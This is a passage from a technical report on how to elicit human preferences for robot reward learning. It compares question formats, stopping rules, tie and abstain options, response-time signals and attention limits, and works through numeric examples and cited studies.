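| Bits per minute | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Choosing among four options gives more information per question but less per minute. It would break even per minute if each question took about 12 seconds. The equal $\beta$ values mean that people are no less careful with four options, but there are more wrong answers to choose from.

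The result depends heavily on the assumptions about how certain the robot already is and which errors people make. If the robot is already 90% sure which option is better, the comparison provides only 0.21 bits, or 1.6 bits per minute. If each of the four options has one lookalike and people confuse only those two, the choice among four provides 1.19 bits, or 4.5 bits per minute, and becomes the better format. The pilot should therefore record which wrong options people pick.

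It also needs many answers. With 200 independent answers in each format, the difference of one bit per minute would be 1.6 times its standard error. Reaching twice the standard error would take about 300 answers in each format, or two hours of answering. Collecting that many is reasonable for a company with thousands of customers but not for a robot in one home, which would have to start from other people's results.

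A fitted $\beta$ may not carry over to new tasks. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the best-fitting value barely changed between reward functions when the simulated people neglected the future, but changed much more when they were too optimistic. Testing several assigned reward functions is therefore worthwhile. If $\beta$ differs a lot between them, people's errors probably aren't just random. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of choosing formats ignores time and mental effort, so the pilot should measure both.

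The designer can test whether a format changes what people say they want by asking the same people about the same real preferences in both formats. Questions with known answers can't show this. Suppose 20 pairs of answers conflict, and in 17 of them the person favoured the slow pass when comparing and the fast one when rating. If errors were random and equally common in both formats, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The result would be strong evidence that the formats differ systematically, but it wouldn't show which is right.

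### Query costs and when to stop

Even the best format eventually stops being worth people's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, which can reflect answering time or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot asks the query with the highest value of

$$\text{gain}(Q) - c(Q)$$

and stops when this is negative for every query. If the designer prices time at 1.5 bits a minute, an eight-second comparison costs 0.2 bits. The robot keeps asking while its best comparison is worth more than that.

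Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that this rule is optimal. Each answer leaves less for later answers to reveal, so if no question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost. But this argument covers only lists fixed in advance, and a robot can choose each question after hearing the previous answer.

Suppose the resident cares about the robot's speed in only one of four rooms, and the robot doesn't know which room or whether she wants it to go fast or slow there. She would answer questions about speed in the other rooms at random. Asking which room matters yields 2 bits and carries a penalty of 2.1. Asking about speed in any one room yields 0.25 bits on average and carries a penalty of 0.5. Neither question is worth asking alone, so under the rule the robot stops immediately. But if the robot learned the room first, asking about speed there would yield 1 bit.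 The two questions together would then yield 3 bits for a total penalty of 2.6. A robot that can ask such follow-up questions should look at least two questions ahead before stopping.

It is also hard to decide how much a bit of information is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set this value using simulated people, so that questions typically ended once the learned reward function had levelled off. In their simulated tasks, questioning then stopped close to the point where total information minus the total penalty for asking questions was highest. But that difference doesn't measure how well the robot behaves, because a robot can identify the best pass even when many details of the reward function remain uncertain.

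Two other rules depend more directly on behaviour. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking for feedback only when the agent's performance falls or stops improving for a set number of steps. This needs a separate measure of performance, such as distance to a goal, which a robot learning someone's taste usually lacks. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the agent requests a comparison only when its two best options have similar expected rewards. The results are preliminary, but the idea is sensible because the answer could change what the agent does.

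### "About equal" and "don't know"

Letting people decline to choose prevents some errors but also loses some correct answers. Bıyık and colleagues model an "about equal" option with a parameter $\delta$, the smallest difference people notice:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta - (r_1 - r_2)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\text{first})\,P(\text{second})$$

With $\delta = 1$, the value they used in simulations, the model predicts:

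| Difference in reward | Wrong, forced choice | Wrong, with option | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 22% |

In the first row, the "about equal" option also cuts correct answers from 73% to 50%. If the passes are known to differ by one point but it is unknown which is better, a forced answer gives the robot 0.16 bits of information and an answer with the option gives it 0.18. The benefit is small because "about equal" doesn't indicate which pass is better. It is larger when the size of the difference is also unknown, since the answer suggests that the difference is small. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the option consistently reduced wrong answers and improved learning.

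Forced choices can also distort estimates of preference strength. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the effect of making people pick at random between items they see as tied. Under the model above, a robot that fits ordinary Bradley–Terry to such answers would estimate differences of 1, 2 and 4 as 0.80, 1.67 and 3.58. Small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones, so rescaling the rewards can't correct the error. Annotation guidelines nonetheless typically excluded ties when *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) appeared.

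People use tie options more on difficult items. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots with enough votes, but 21.1% across closely matched pairs. Dropping the ties makes chatbots look easier to tell apart than they are, while counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduces the apparent gaps between them.

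People tend to answer "don't know" more often on harder items. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) used 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people had sorted into categories. People answered 97.2% of the complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 82.7% of the hardest. If a designer discards the "don't know" responses, the remaining data will contain too many easy items. The share of complaints answered also varied by person, from roughly 75% to 97%, so a "don't know" is weaker evidence that an item is hard when it comes from someone who says it often.

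*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) argues, citing earlier work, that an "unsure" option helps to identify ambiguous items and doesn't encourage people to avoid thinking. Designers can check this in a pilot by looking at obvious questions, since someone who often answers "don't know" to these is probably saving effort.

"About equal" and "don't know" should be separate buttons, because "about equal" is a judgment about the items, while "don't know" means the person can't judge them. Even with both buttons, someone who overlooks an important difference may sincerely answer "about equal".

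### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A designer doesn't have to use one format throughout. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, developed a method that chooses between a thumbs-up-or-down rating and a comparison at every step. The aim is to find the best few items in a large set, such as job applicants or product ideas. If item $i$ has value $\theta_i$ and people give a thumbs-up to items above a standard $\theta_0$, then

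$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\big(\beta_1(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big), \qquad P(\text{thumbs-up for } i) = \Phi\big(\beta_0(\theta_i-\theta_0)\big)$$

Formats therefore differ in both accuracy and cost. The designer can calibrate the model from three quantities: how often people compare two random items correctly, how often they rate an item correctly, and what share of items they give a thumbs-up.

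At each step, the software estimates which items belong among the best and how much value it would lose by including or excluding the wrong ones. For every possible rating and comparison, it calculates how much the answer should reduce that loss per unit of cost, then asks the question with the highest score. Near the end of the budget, it gives credit only to questions whose answers could immediately change the selection.

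Ratings usually come first and comparisons later. A few ratings are enough to set aside the poor items, whereas early comparisons may waste effort deciding which of two poor items is worse. Once only good items remain, most get a thumbs-up, so comparisons separate them better.

Goldberger and Rudi also found that measuring uncertainty alone can be misleading. Unlike comparisons, ratings show the average value of all the items. An early version of their method gave credit for this information, so it favoured ratings, although the average doesn't help to identify the best items. The average matters only if the robot also needs a fixed scale, like the one the rating anchors provided in the painting study.

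The method has so far been tested only on simulated people, who rated items correctly 75% of the time and compared them correctly 85% of the time, with 10 to 160 items. Goldberger and Rudi measured how much less the selected items were worth than the true best ones. With ratings alone, this loss was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with the mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When it cost three times as much, the loss was 57% to 167% higher than before for comparisons alone and 43% to 88% higher for the mixture.

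A simple schedule that uses ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second came fairly close to the adaptive method. The adaptive method did better in 22 of 24 setups, by up to 29%, but the schedule is easier to explain and run, so many designers could reasonably use it.

The assumed accuracies favor comparisons heavily, implying that comparing two items involves about half as much noise as rating each and subtracting. Experiments by Shah and colleagues suggested noise reductions of only 12% to 39%. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the noise in ratings here includes disagreement about what deserves a thumbs-up. But a designer whose pilot finds a smaller advantage for comparisons should expect to use more ratings.

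Underestimating people's accuracy can increase the loss more than overestimating it. When simulated people were more accurate than the method assumed (85% and 90%), the loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than if the method had used their true accuracy. When they were less accurate (65% and 75%), the loss was slightly lower. More accurate people gave good items a thumbs-up more consistently than the method assumed. Its estimates for those items became overconfident, and it started comparing them before it had collected enough ratings of the others. The advice to choose a low $\beta$ when unsure is therefore less safe when $\beta$ also determines what to ask next.

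### Strength of preference without a harder question

Response times might reveal how strong a preference is without a slider or a second question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that they cost almost nothing to collect. The usual explanation for why they help is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. A larger difference in reward makes the evidence build up faster. With the boundaries used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a difference of $v$ gives

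$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

The first formula is the standard choice model with $\beta = 1$. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) explains that the drift-diffusion model reduces to that model when researchers ignore response times.

Response times help most when the choice is easy. If $v$ rises from 3 to 6, the probability of choosing the better option rises only from 95% to 99.8%, so a robot would need many answers to detect the change from choices alone, but the average decision time falls by 45%. Real response times also include reading, watching and pressing a button. Someone who spends 20 seconds watching two clips may take only a fraction of a second longer when the choice is difficult.

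Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid assuming an exact relationship between time and strength. They divide comparisons into groups in which times should be comparable, such as all the answers from one person, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. They then train the reward function so that faster choices correspond to larger differences. If $s_j$ is the predicted reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, the probability of a ranking of $k$ comparisons is

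$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}$$

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison, placed last, with no difference in reward. It pushes every $s_j$ above zero, so the reward function also learns which item won. When the group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry.

On simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the performance of Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% as much data. It kept an advantage even when the response times were noisy and different groups answered at different speeds.

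Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a set of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, and found that real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. They suggest this is because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which lengthened the recorded times. When annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference determined the rankings, the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward functions, rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

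Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better, raising the score by 3.0 points and matching Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But this method requires extra annotation unless several people have already judged every pair. It could also strengthen a bias the annotators share, such as a preference for longer replies. For now, a designer should record response times, since this takes almost no effort, but test them on pilot questions before training on them.

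### Do easy questions miss what matters?

A robot that selects questions people can answer reliably might avoid asking about the close trade-offs that matter most. The resident can easily say that she prefers a gentle pass to a collision, but it's harder for her to say how much extra delay she would accept for another half metre of distance, a choice the robot may face every day.

Easy questions are uninformative once the robot can predict the answers, so a robot that maximises information gain may still ask hard ones. Suppose the robot has narrowed the resident's preferences to two equally likely reward functions and can ask about either of two pairs, with $\beta = 1$.

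| | Close pair | Easy pair |
|---|---|---|
| First option's lead under function A | 1 | 5 |
| First option's lead under function B | −1 | 3 |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 27% | Under 5% |
| Information gain | 0.16 bits | 0.01 bits |

The robot will ask about the close pair, although the resident will get it wrong more than a quarter of the time.

This reply assumes that the model of human error is right. If weighing distance against delay is so difficult that her true $\beta$ for the close pair is 0.25, she will be wrong 44% of the time and the question will yield only 0.01 bits. A robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ will overestimate that yield about fourteenfold. If her true $\beta$ is 1 but the robot assumes 0.25 for trade-offs, it will prefer the easy question and never settle the difficult one, which is the problem raised in the objection. Pilot questions should therefore include trade-offs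 between features, with a separate $\beta$ for them if people find them harder.

In some simulations, favouring close questions more strongly worked better than maximising information gain. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), questions near the boundary between preferring one option and the other took 413 answers to reach 10% error, compared with 563 for maximising information gain and 958 for random questions. This is a reason not to filter out close questions, but simulated people don't get confused or tired by trade-offs unless researchers program them to.

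A question can also be hard because people overlook the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes options that are close in value from options whose important difference is hidden. If residents split evenly between two passes, the passes may be equally good, or one may be much worse because the robot's arm swings towards a toddler in the corner of the video, where few people look. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

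Xing models attention as a $\beta$ that varies from question to question, and proves that a robot can't make up for people's lack of attention by choosing its questions cleverly. Suppose one pass is two points better, and the robot must identify it with at most a 10% chance of error. At $\beta = 0.1$, any method needs at least 64 answers. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples this minimum.

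Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most people answer each question correctly. In an example based on Xing's, pass A is best, B is second and C is worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious beside B but easy to miss beside A. If the robot asks about each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks B first, and more answers of the same kind would only make the robot more certain that B is best.

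Xing looked for signs of this problem in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes and found more circular preferences than chance would explain. Uneven attention could produce them, but so could combining votes from people with different tastes or on different prompts.

A designer can check whether people miss differences between options by including known differences in the pilot. If people split evenly between a safe pass and one in which the arm swings towards a toddler, the robot should point out the arm or show the clip from another angle. Merker and colleagues found that naming the relevant feature improved learning, and they suggest broadening the instruction to cover more features as the robot becomes more certain. The resident could first judge the arm's movement alone, then weigh it against delay once she knows where to look.
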